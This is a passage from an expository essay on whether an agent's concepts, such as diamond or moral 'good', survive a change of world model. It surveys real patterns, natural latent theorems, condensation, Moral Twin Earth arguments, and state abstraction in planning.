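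Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, suggests a practical substitute, the length of a model plus the length of the corrections it needs. He notes that there are usually several efficient ways to compress the same data. The best one for an agent depends on how much detail and accuracy it needs and how much computation it can do. If those needs change along with the model, the concept that gives the best compression may change too.

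### Whether every pattern is real

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, rejects the idea that compression separates real patterns from the rest. One can divide any data into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways, because any pattern can be chosen. For example, the readings 5, 7, 6 are 4, 4, 4 plus 1, 3, 2, but they are also 100, 0, 8 plus −95, 7, −2.

Scientists often divide one set of data in several ways. Measurements of sea level around the world show a bulge at the equator, about 20 kilometres higher than the poles, caused by the Earth's rotation. They also show hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, so that the sea around Iceland is about 150 metres higher than the sea around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and winds produce much smaller differences, such as the 20 centimetres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. A researcher who studies one of these patterns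 treats the others as noise. McAllister argues that if any pattern is real, then all are, because the world causes the whole of every measurement, and so something in the world must cause each component, however arbitrary.

McAllister also argues that compression depends too much on the accompanying noise to show which patterns are real. Suppose a cause leaves a pattern in the data, and this pattern compresses the data better than a bogus one does. Changing the other causes at work could make the bogus pattern compress the new data better, even though the first cause still acted exactly as before.

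Petersen answered an earlier version of McAllister's case by requiring that a pattern and the corrections for its errors together be shorter than the data. The sequence 100, 0, 8 fails this test because it takes at least as long to write down as the readings do and still leaves errors to correct. More than one pattern in the same data can pass, since the best description of a temperature record would include both the daily and the yearly cycle.

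Ladyman also proposes checking whether something shows up in several independent kinds of data. The last sceptics accepted that atoms exist after very different experiments gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. A pattern that does well because it fits the noise in one experiment is unlikely to do as well in others. McAllister does not accept this check either.

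The disagreement is partly about the word "real". McAllister applies it to any pattern that has a cause, while Dennett applies it to patterns that help with prediction. McAllister's experiment shows that the best compression of some data can miss a cause. Dennett can accept this, since he already denies that his noisiest image contains the squares that the program was printing. Dennett's sense of the word is more useful for matching concepts. If every component of the data counted as real, an agent that valued ghosts could always pick out some component of the noises it had recorded and call it a ghost. The search can fail if a pattern must shorten the description of the data even after its errors are listed.

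### Rare things that matter

A concept saves more bits the more often it helps to predict something, but a concept that an agent's goal depends on may rarely apply. Suppose an agent has examined a million clear stones, of which one was a diamond and the rest were glass. A model with no concept of diamond can use "clear stone" for all of them and record one exception. Picking out one stone in a million takes about 20 bits, and recording how that stone behaved takes a few more. Defining "diamond" could easily take more than that. The shortest description would then leave the concept out, and an agent that adopted that description would have no concept to match with its goal.

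In Dennett's example of a rare event, Brown expects Ella to decide to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can attribute his error to noise. Dennett considers this no more arbitrary than Brown doing the same after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. The comparison is fair if we are only counting errors, but an agent that cared about Ella could not treat the two errors as equal.

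The builders could give more weight to errors about important things. Engineers do something similar when they compress speech, weighting each kind of distortion by how much it matters. Dennett also allows the choice of pattern to depend on how dangerous errors are. But to give extra weight to errors about Ella's life, the builders must first identify the cases in the new model where her life is at stake. The agent's values are defined in the old model's terms, so the builders would already need to have matched those terms with the new model.

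## Theorems on when two models must share a variable

Two models can compress the same data equally well and still use different concepts, as Jones's and Brown's accounts of Ella do. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask what conditions Alice's variables must meet for her to be certain that Bob's determine them, without knowing which variables Bob uses. If Alice's model is an agent's old one and Bob's is its new one, an answer would let the agent's builders check in advance whether a concept will survive a discovery.

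Different minds seem to share many concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. Researchers also find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks. This evidence suggests that Quine's indeterminacy is less of a problem in practice than in theory, but it doesn't show which concepts avoid the problem.

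### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose both agents predict two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and assign the same probability to every combination of their values. A latent variable Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent once its value is known:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ).

Λ is redundant if each observable determines it without the other:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

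A natural latent meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the detailed states of two separate chunks of the gas, each with a great many molecules. Measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Temperature also mediates between the chunks. Collisions scramble everything else, so once you know the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help you predict the details of the other.

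The two observables can be states of the same system at different times. If one feature of the system persists while the rest gets scrambled, that feature is a natural latent between the early state and the late one. For example, a stone's position, temperature and coating of dust may all change in a year, but if it is a diamond, it will still scratch glass. Whether the stone is a diamond is therefore a natural latent between what an agent observed last year and what it observes now.

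### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator in Bob's model and Λ′ a redundant variable in Alice's. The argument for the exact case is short:

1. Fix the value of Λ. Because Λ mediates, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are now independent.
2. *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are then independent too, since each depends on only one of the observables.
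3. But both are equal to Λ′, so they always agree.
4. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. If each could take two values, they would sometimes differ.
5. So fixing Λ also fixes Λ′, which means that Λ′ is a function of Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams of how the variables depend on one another, and *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a more compact algebraic proof. In the gas example, any model that fully explains why the two chunks resemble each other must contain the temperature in some form, even if no single variable represents it.

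Real cases are only approximate, so the theorem also has a version with errors measured in bits. Let *H*(Λ′ | Λ) be the average number of bits needed to specify Λ′ for someone who already knows Λ. If Λ leaves ε_med bits of the connection between the observables unexplained, and each observable leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′, then

*H*(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to noting whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med is 0. The two medians nearly always agree, except when the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03 either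 way, so about 6 per cent of the possible biases are too close to call, and in those cases the second batch leaves about one bit of doubt about the first median. The exact average is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. (The first batch determines its own median perfectly, so a more careful calculation halves the bound. The true figure is about 0.04.)

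The median in this example is redundant, but it is not a natural latent. A batch with 990 heads and a batch with 510 have the same median but lead to very different predictions about the next batch. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth would capture more of the connection between the batches. But every extra dividing line creates more borderline cases where the two batches disagree, so an agent has to balance the two kinds of error.

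### The guarantee in both directions

The translatability theorem follows almost immediately. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a latent variable that mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Then Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows directly from the theorem about mediators, because Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. For the "only if" half, Alice's guarantee has to cover every mediator Bob might use, including *X*₁, which is a mediator because it doesn't vary once its value is known and so can't be correlated with anything. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of *X*₁. Bob might also use *X*₂, so her variable must be a function of *X*₂ as well, which makes it redundant. If both agents use natural latents over the same observables, each variable is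 a function of the other.

The "only if" half shows merely that a concept could lack a match in some possible model if it is not a natural latent. The model in the proof treats one of the observations as its own explanation, and scientists rarely adopt a theory like that. A concept that is not a natural latent may therefore still have a match in the model that the agent actually adopts.

Often there is no guarantee, because an exact natural latent exists only when some function of *X*₁ always equals some function of *X*₂ and the observables are independent given that value. Suppose two of Ella's friends each report whether she is happy. Each says yes half the time, and they agree nine times out of ten. Every combination of answers sometimes occurs, so only a constant satisfies redundancy exactly, but a constant does not explain the 0.53 bits of information that the reports share. The first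 friend's report mediates perfectly, but it fails redundancy because the second friend's report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Each error is about half of the one bit of information in a single report.

More evidence can help. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a die of unknown bias. One roll reveals very little about the bias, but if we split 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500, each batch gives a good estimate of it, and the bias becomes an approximate natural latent. Hundreds of independent observations of Ella could likewise make her happiness one. But some things people value leave hardly any traces. If someone vanished ten years ago, there may be no two sets of observations that would each reveal whether he is living well, so the theorem offers no guarantee for that concept.

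### A proof that failed and a replacement

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser form of redundancy, which they call stochastic. It requires only that, once one observable is known, the other adds nothing about the latent variable, so neither observable has to determine that variable. A reader of their work gave the example of a room whose temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. Someone who has seen the mirror may learn nothing more about the temperature from the goose pimples, but still doesn't know the temperature. A deterministic natural latent for this room would be whether the temperature is below the point at which the mirror fogs, provided that goose pimples appear at about the same point.

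Deterministic natural latents give a cleaner guarantee, but stochastic ones are easier to test for in data. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with comparable error. They published a proof in August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but it now carries a notice that one step was invalid.

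The faulty step came from their *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. It replaces the latent variable with a sample drawn using only one of the observables. The new variable satisfies one of the two redundancy conditions perfectly, and the lemma implied that it nearly satisfies the other. In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample in which the resampled error was more than ten times the larger of the original errors, and further examples showed that this ratio can be arbitrarily large. The proof used an approximation that is accurate when two probabilities are nearly equal, but in the counterexamples both probabilities are tiny and one is many times the other. Lorell soon proved a similar lemma for another measure of error in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), but this did not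 settle the original conjecture.

The conjecture turned out to be true. Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, published a new proof, which he produced with language models and checked with the proof assistant Lean. For any stochastic latent Λ, there is a deterministic function Γ of the observables such that

*I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Γ) + *H*(Γ | *X*₁) + *H*(Γ | *X*₂) ≤ *C* · [*I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) + *I*(Λ; *X*₁ | *X*₂) + *I*(Λ; *X*₂ | *X*₁)].

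Here *I*(*A*; *B* | *D*) is the number of bits that *A* and *B* reveal about each other to someone who already knows *D*. Each side sums one mediation error and two redundancy errors. Lorell's proof gave *C* = 1,771. Later contributions lowered *C* to 698 and then 96, and showed that it cannot be less than 1.948.

If *C* is 96, a stochastic natural latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees that a deterministic one exists with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is nearly all the information a yes-or-no concept can carry. The result is therefore reassuring in principle but too weak to rely on unless the stochastic latent's error is extremely small. The translatability theorem does not depend on this result, because it assumes deterministic redundancy.

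### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable common to all the observables, but most models contain many concepts that each concern only some of the data. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) applies to whole systems of such concepts. Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at a time, and a clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of those questions. The aim is to divide the text among notebooks so that the clerk never carries more than the answers need. Ordinary compression would pack everything into one short, unreadable volume, which the clerk would have to fetch in full for every visitor.

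In the mathematical version, each latent variable Λ_A has a scope *A*, the set of observables it contributes to. The variables whose scopes include an observable must together be enough to reconstruct it. A question about a set of observables *S* requires every latent variable whose scope overlaps *S*, and the cost is the conditioned score:

score(*S*) = Σ *H*(Λ_A | all Λ_B with *B* larger than *A* and containing it), summed over every *A* that overlaps *S*.

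The entropy *H* is conditional because anyone who needs Λ_A will also have fetched the variables whose larger scopes contain its own, so Λ_A need not repeat their information. The score is at least *H*(*X*_S), the information in the observables themselves. A condensation is perfect if the score equals this lower bound for every *S*.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin flip chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Each word carries two bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it, but the three words together carry only four because they share the topic bit. One can store each word whole, store the topic once for all three words, or mistakenly store the topic as if it applied only to the second and third. The table shows how many bits each option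 takes.

| Question about | Least possible | Words stored whole | Topic stored for all three | Topic stored for words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the arrangement that stores the topic for all three words is perfect. The one that stores it for words 2 and 3 contains the right concept but gives it the wrong scope, and it counts the topic twice whenever a question involves both copies.

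The same thing happens on a larger scale with clusters of points. Suppose an agent sees 36 points on a plane, in four clusters of the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. A model could predict each point from all the points before it, but answering a question about the last point would then require the whole model. A generative neural network that turns one block of random numbers into all 36 points has this problem for every question. A better model has one variable for the shape, one for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster, and one for the remaining noise in each point. Answering a question about a single point then requires only four variables. The score is still slightly above the minimum, because one point shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is.

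A condensation is perfect exactly when it allows the observables to be reconstructed and meets two other conditions. The first, which resembles redundancy, is that any one observable in a variable's scope is enough to recover that variable. The second, which resembles mediation, is that each variable is independent of all the others, except those whose scopes lie inside its own, once the variables whose larger scopes contain its own are known.

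Eisenstat's agreement theorem relates any two perfect condensations of the same observables. For any scope *A*, the collection of all variables in one model whose scopes equal or contain *A* is a function of the corresponding collection in the other model, and vice versa. When the scores are only close to perfect, some information may leak into neighbouring scopes, and recovering one model's collection may require a slightly wider collection from the other.

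Two collections of variables can match even when the individual variables in them do not. In Kirchner's example, one model might record whether the first word comes first or second alphabetically within its topic, so that "cat" and "hammer" get 0 while "dog" and "saw" get 1. Another might give 0 to "cat" and "saw" and 1 to "dog" and "hammer". Both arrangements are perfect, yet without the topic, the first model's bit gives no information about the second model's. The topic matches because no variable has a larger scope. An agent that valued the first model's bit could still work it out in the second model, but no single variable there corresponds to it.

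Natural latents are a special case of condensation. If Λ is a natural latent over several observables, we can construct a condensation by giving Λ the scope of all of them and storing each observable at its own scope. The score for a set *S* of observables is *H*(Λ) plus the sum of *H*(*X*ᵢ | Λ) over *S*. This equals *H*(*X*_S, Λ) by mediation, which equals *H*(*X*_S) by redundancy, so the condensation is perfect. If two agents each have a natural latent over these observables, the two latents are at the top of their respective condensations. The agreement theorem then implies that each latent is a function of the other, as Wentworth and Lorell had proved directly.

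Demski points out that perfect condensations are not always possible either, even approximately. For example, let two observables be fair coin flips and let a third record whether they match. Any two of the three are independent, so no variable worth storing can be recovered from each of them, and the model has to store all three separately. That takes three bits, but the minimum is two, because any two of the observables determine the third.

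### Where one-to-one matching fails

Pairing the individual variables of two models requires the further condition that the scopes within each model differ clearly from one another. Many real structures do not meet this condition. In a photograph of a tree, one variable might describe the tree's position and general shape, and another the shape of a branch. If the branch is small, a scattered sample of pixels can reveal the tree's position and general shape without revealing the shape of the branch. If the branch is a large limb, seeing the tree involves seeing much of the limb, so two good models may divide the information between the variables differently.

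A random walk has no preferred scale. Consider a walk of 1,000 steps, each one unit forward or back with equal probability, where the observables are the positions after each step. Because each step is independent of the past, the two halves of the walk are independent given the position at step 500. One model might therefore store that position as a shared variable, then the positions at steps 250 and 750, and continue dividing the walk into shorter stretches. Another model might divide it first at step 430 and then at other places. Both models fully account for the dependence between their stretches, and nothing about the walk favours one set of divisions over the other.

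The position at step 500 is the main variable in the first model and a minor detail in the second, but the second model still constrains it. If that model's nearest cuts are at steps 490 and 510, the positions there leave a standard deviation of about 2.2 for the position at step 500, compared with about 22 when only the starting position is known. So each variable in one model corresponds roughly to a few in the other. Physicists face a similar situation with a magnet near its critical temperature, which contains islands of every size that can be averaged over in more than one way.

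Kirchner found another kind of mismatch in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The input was five random words followed by a repeat of the first, and the concept of interest was which of 50 possible words came first, which carries about 5.6 bits. Kirchner extracted four yes-or-no features from the network's internal values in two ways. A sparse autoencoder, which picks out rarely active features, found ones such as "the first word is *gym*", each true about 2 per cent of the time. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in the values, gave features that each covered about a fifth of the words. Four features of the sparse autoencoder's kind carry only about 0.6 bits about the word, while four of the other kind can carry up to 2.9, and principal component analysis got the better score. On artificial data built from rare yes-or-no concepts, the sparse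 autoencoder did much better and came 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score.

The experiment shows that a method's assumptions about the shape of a concept affect whether it finds the concept in one piece. Kirchner acknowledges that it does not test the agreement theorem, and suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting points to see whether their best features agree.

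The choice of observables matters as much as the choice of method. In random twelve-token windows of web text (a token is a word or part of a word), none of Kirchner's methods found shared concepts worth storing. Kirchner attributes this to treating each position in the window as an observable, since the third position in one passage has no particular connection to the third in another. Phrases and clauses might work better as observables. Demski points out that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme on them. So two observers can expect to converge only if they divide the data in similar ways and at similar scales. For example, the old model might treat each lasting stone as one observable, while the new model treats each moment of a stone's existence as a separate observable. The theorems do not apply until someone has matched the stones with the moments,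 which was also the difficulty with Quine's rabbits.

### After a discovery

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but an agent usually changes its model because the old one made a wrong prediction. The theorems can still apply to part of the data, since Wentworth and Lorell allow the agents to disagree about other observables. The atomic and nuclear models make much the same predictions about which stones scratch glass and how they burn, so the models are guaranteed to share a concept that links those observations. The guarantee does not cover what happens in a particle accelerator, where the models disagree.

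The gas example seems less helpful here. Its observables are the detailed states of molecules, and an agent that believed heat was a fluid had no such states in its model. Comparing that agent's concept of temperature with a physicist's would require observables that both understand, such as thermometer readings from different parts of the container. This is possible for temperature because people could measure it before they understood it. It would be harder for a concept whose only evidence is described in terms that the new model no longer includes.

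A natural latent in one model may not remain one in another model that nearly agrees with it. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) describes the danger of adding even a tiny chance of something different. The errors in the theorems are average numbers of bits, so an unlikely event can add a lot to them if it involves enough information. Suppose the new model allows a one-in-a-million chance that the two observables are recordings of ten billion random bits each, with nine-tenths of the bits agreeing. Such recordings share about 5.3 billion bits of information, so this chance adds about 5,300 bits to the average amount that the old variable fails to explain.

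Alice's variable then no longer mediates, so the two agents' natural latents are no longer guaranteed to match. But if her variable has only a few possible values, a mediator in Bob's model will still nearly determine it, because that half of the argument requires only that the two observables nearly always indicate the same value for it. This gives the builders a simpler test than full agreement between the models. They can check whether the new model predicts that the old ways of recognising diamond will keep giving the same result as one another.

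A successful test establishes only that some function of the new model's variables gives the old concept's value. If the new model describes every nucleus and electron in a stone, that function may be extremely complicated, and the theorem does not provide it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words go with which natural latents. The agent can calculate the old concept's value by predicting *X*₁ with its new model and applying its old recognition rule *f*₁ to the prediction. This sorts things by how they would have looked to the agent before the discovery.

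The theorems also cannot distinguish concepts that always coincide in the data, as hearts and kidneys were assumed to. The value of either concept determines the other, so in terms of information they are the same variable. The theorems cannot distinguish the two candidates for carbon that disagree only about carbon-14 either, because a carbon-14 diamond is outside the data on which the two models agree, or is too improbable there to affect the average much.

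A more troubling case is a concept that ought to have no match. Suppose people in an old house believe that a ghost walks on some nights and rattles the doors upstairs and downstairs. They can infer from rattling on either floor that the ghost is walking. Once they know whether it is walking on a given night, the details of the noise upstairs don't help them predict the details downstairs. "The ghost is walking" is then a natural latent over the two sets of noises. Later they learn that the wind rattles the doors. The theorem still applies, so the new model is guaranteed to determine the value of the old variable, and the ghost was "walking" exactly when the wind blew hard enough. Schurz's theorem has the same consequence if the ghost has more than one observable sign. But someone who wanted the ghost to have company has no reason to care about the wind.

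## Same place in the agent's decisions

Under the same-decision-role criterion, a candidate is the old concept if the agent's choices depend on it in the way they used to depend on the old concept. The people in the old house could predict the rattling doors from the wind as well as they had from the ghost. But if they used to leave food out on nights when the ghost walked, they would not leave it out for the wind, so the wind does not meet this criterion.

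To state this exactly, let *c* be 1 if the agent believes that the concept applies to something and 0 if it does not, and let *b* stand for everything else it believes about the situation. Let π₀(*c*, *b*) be the action it chose under the old model, and let π₁ be the corresponding rule for the candidate under the new one. The candidate passes if

π₁(*c*, *b*′) = π₀(*c*, *b*)

for both values of *c* and every pair of matching situations *b* and *b*′. For example, an agent with room in its bag used to pick up any stone it believed to be diamond and leave the rest. If it now picks up stones in which six-proton nuclei each bond to four others of their kind, and leaves the rest, that arrangement has taken over the decision role of diamond.

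The definition has to include the situations in which the agent makes its decisions, because "pick it up if the concept applies" also describes how another agent uses its concept of gold. But matching the situations means comparing what the agent picked up before with what it picks up now, which on familiar cases is close to comparing extensions. Comparing decisions and comparing extensions give different results when people use a word to make the same kind of decision but apply it to different things, as often happens with moral words.

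### Moral Twin Earth

The best argument for the criterion began as an attack on a theory by Richard Boyd, on which moral words work like "water". According to Boyd, a word refers to the property that regulates its use. This means roughly that people's contact with the property tends, over time, to make what they say with the word truer of it, as contact with H₂O has improved chemists' beliefs about water. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, grant for the sake of argument that a single property regulates everyone's use of "good" on Earth. They then imagine a race of Martians who use moral words much as we do but who would settle on a different moral theory. In an earlier and better-known version of their story, the second community lives on a planet called Moral Twin Earth. As Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, reconstructs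 it, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Both communities use "good" to guide action. They usually do what they call good, give it special weight when deciding, and resent people who fail to do it.
2. Different properties regulate the two uses. On Earth, the property is maximising happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, it is passing Immanuel Kant's test, which asks whether one could will that everyone act in the same way.
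3. If Boyd is right, "good" therefore refers to a different property on each planet.
4. Suppose an Earthling says it is good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a twin says it is not. On Boyd's theory both could be right, and they are talking past each other.
5. But they seem to disagree about the killing.
6. So Boyd's theory is wrong about "good".

A visitor to Putnam's Twin Earth who learned about XYZ would decide that the local word "water" meant something else. It is hard to imagine a visitor to Moral Twin Earth deciding the same about "good". Horgan and Timmons likewise expect that if humans and the Martians in their thought experiment met, learned each other's languages and began to trade, they would translate each other's moral words and argue about morality.

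They also find a real case in Putnam's account of his dispute with his colleague Robert Nozick, who thought it wrong for governments to spend money on welfare or even schools. Both men had thought hard about the question and knew the same facts. If different standards regulated their use of "wrong", Boyd's theory would imply that they had different concepts and no real dispute.

R. M. Hare told an earlier story of this kind in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a phrase book that gives the local word for "good". The missionary applies the word to meek and gentle people, while the cannibals apply it to people who are bold and collect more scalps than average. If the word simply described those people, the two sides would be reporting different facts and have nothing to argue about. Hare concluded that "good" and the local word are both used mainly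 to commend.

In a later version, Hare considered two cultures that disagree about whether it is wrong to fight for one's country. Eklund (2012), in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, objects that even on a descriptive theory, the cultures might mean the same thing by "wrong" and just have different beliefs about a single property. Horgan and Timmons avoid this objection by stipulating that two properties are involved.

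Their argument counts against Boyd, but it doesn't by itself show that a shared role makes two concepts the same. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* uses "referential stability" for the stronger claim that concepts with the same practical role must refer to the same property. Whether Moral Twin Earth supports this claim depends on what explains the apparent disagreement.

### Explaining the disagreement

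Some critics accept that the two communities have different concepts and do not disagree. They attribute the contrary impression to details the story omits or to the limits of what readers can know. Rubin (2014) defends Horgan and Timmons against this reply in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*. Levy's *Moore on Twin Earth* presents the critics' view that either the twins agree with us or they are not making moral judgements at all.

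Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, asks what Earth's moralists would think at the end of their inquiries, when they had considered every argument for the twins' theory and rejected it. Merli thinks they would deny that the twins meant the same by "right", and that we should trust their judgement over ours because they know more. This seems doubtful, because a philosopher who has rejected every argument for Kant's ethics normally thinks that Kant was wrong about morality, not that he was discussing something else.

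Väyrynen defends Boyd by asking what happens as the two communities go on reasoning. If their views converge, the same property probably regulated both uses from the start, and Boyd's theory also implies that they share a concept. If their views never converge, even without bias, at most one community is approaching the truth about goodness. The other must have started with much worse beliefs, reasoned less reliably, or used the word for another purpose. In any of these cases, Väyrynen argues, it is no longer clear that the two words mean the same thing. This is a good defence of Boyd, but it would be little help to an agent that has just changed its model and must act before its reasoning converges.

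In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow argue that people can disagree even when they mean different things by a word. In one of their examples, Kano says it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and Sonya is horrified. Where Kano comes from, "conscious" means "able to speak". They have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, because Kano approves of torturing any creature that can speak and Sonya disapproves of torturing any creature that is conscious. Similarly, two people who mean different things by "obligatory" can disagree about whether there are weighty reasons to give to charity. Other philosophers say the conflict is between people's attitudes to giving, or between their views about how to use the word.

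This reply weakens the decision-role criterion the most. If conflicting beliefs or attitudes explain the apparent disagreement, Moral Twin Earth shows only that communities whose words have the same role can conflict, not that they share a concept. However, the charity example assumes that both people mean the same thing by "reason", and one could retell the Twin Earth story about that word. An explanation based on attitudes avoids this problem.

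Janice Dowell doubts that the intuition is evidence of anything. She argues that competent English speakers can judge whether a liquid is water, but that ordinary competence does not equip them to judge whether a word in an imaginary foreign language means the same as one of theirs, as the Moral Twin Earth story requires. Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* responds with a story that requires only a moral judgement. An astronaut wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash that may have damaged the part of the brain that makes moral judgements. It seems clear to the astronaut that it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. A nurse then says that the astronaut comes from a planet where aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts and everyone approves of the push. If Boyd's theory were right, this news should settle whether the push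 is wrong, but Sinhababu thinks it leaves the question open.

*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* adapts the story from two communities to a single thinker, which is closer to the case of an agent that changes its model. It starts from a case by Paul Boghossian about a man who moves from Earth to Putnam's Twin Earth without realising it. The man sees a lake, remembers one from his youth, and concludes there is water in both. On a causal theory, his memory involves the concept of H₂O and his perception involves the concept of XYZ, so he has made a logical error that he could not detect by reflecting on his thoughts. The paper then moves a thinker to a planet where a different property regulates "ought". The causal theory implies that this thinker also has two concepts, even though both play the same part in his deliberation. That is hard to believe, which is probably the best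 reason to think an agent's concept of what it ought to do can stay the same across a change of model solely because its role does.

### From "good" to diamond

Most words for things that people might tell an agent to value work differently from "good". Sinhababu repeats the hospital story with "water". If the astronaut believed that water was H₂O and then learned that XYZ regulated the word at home, they would accept that water was XYZ. Names work the same way. If you remember your friend Ben as short, but learn that your memory is damaged and that the tall man in the photograph is the one you have always called Ben, you will accept that Ben is tall.

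"Diamond" seems to belong with "water". Suppose the astronaut remembers diamonds as carbon, and the nurse reports that the stones mined at home under that name are silicon carbide. The astronaut would conclude that diamonds, in the home language, are silicon carbide. People on an ordinary Earth might pay the same prices for their diamonds and give them at the same ceremonies. Even so, if a jeweller from one planet said "this is diamond" and a jeweller from the other said it was not, they would not be contradicting each other. Intuitively, the two words differ in meaning because they name different materials, even though they play the same role in people's decisions.

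The criterion is therefore much more plausible for a goal like "do what is right" than for "make diamonds". Many valued concepts fall between the two. "Cruel", for example, both describes an act and condemns it. An agent told to prevent cruelty might find that the acts it had been preventing were no longer the ones it had reason to condemn. The concept's role in the agent's decisions would then determine how the agent uses the word, but not which acts the word covers.

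### Whether a role can fix a reference

Even for "ought", it is unclear how a word's role could determine what it refers to. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, uses "normative role" to mean whatever distinguishes the use of words like "ought" from that of other words. Two concepts are "conflicting alternatives" if they have the same normative role but refer to different properties. The decision-role criterion would count such concepts as the same, so it is reliable only if no conflicting alternatives exist.

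Eklund gives two reasons to think that two words could play the same role in decisions but refer to different properties. First, prominent theories of reference also appeal to other factors, such as causes or widely held beliefs, and those can vary while the role stays the same. Second, it is mysterious how facts about motivation could pick out one property rather than another. Horgan and Timmons raise a related problem for defining moral words by the platitudes that everybody accepts about them. They argue that those platitudes contain too little information to single out a definite property.

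In his 2012 paper, Eklund imagines meeting people who do what they "ought*" to do. They are about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good, and we tell them that they ought not to. They agree, but reply that they ought* to, and everything both sides say is true. If we add that one ought to do what one ought to do, they can answer that one ought* to do what one ought* to do. They sacrifice the child, and we feel that they have missed something, but any word we use to say what they missed will have a counterpart in their language.

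Eklund argues that even if our "ought" referred to a more natural property than theirs, in Lewis's sense, that would not favor ours. He imagines two communities that use "tasty" for different foods. The foods one community calls tasty all happen to contain the same chemical, so its word refers to a more natural property, but nobody would conclude that its members have better taste. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, makes the more general point that no discovery about what "ought" refers to can settle what to do. Two communities could know all the facts about both properties and still clash over whether to kill one person to save five.

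Now suppose the two communities are one agent before and after a change of model. The word "ought" still guides its planning, so by the decision-role criterion it has kept its concept. But it used to protect the child and now it doesn't, and its builders would certainly regard that as a change in its values.

### Grouping states by what to do

Computer scientists developed a more exact version of the criterion to simplify planning problems. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, explains the usual setting, a Markov decision process. When the environment is in state *s*, the agent chooses an action *a* and may receive a reward. The chance of each next state depends only on *s* and *a*. Let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and chooses as well as possible from then on.

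In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared five rules for treating different states as one. The strictest, bisimulation, requires the same rewards and the same chances of moving to each group of states. A looser rule merges two states if every action has the same *Q*\* in both. The loosest merges them if some action is best in both.

Suppose an agent finds stones one at a time and can keep or sell each one. Keeping a diamond earns it 10 points immediately, while keeping a ruby earns it 5 points now and 5 next year. Points next year count as much as points now.

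| Stone | *Q*\* if kept | *Q*\* if sold | Grouped by *Q*\* | Grouped by best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 10 | 4 | Group 1 | Keep |
| Ruby | 10 | 4 | Group 1 | Keep |
| Pearl | 7 | 4 | Group 2 | Keep |
| Glass | 0 | 1 | Group 3 | Sell |

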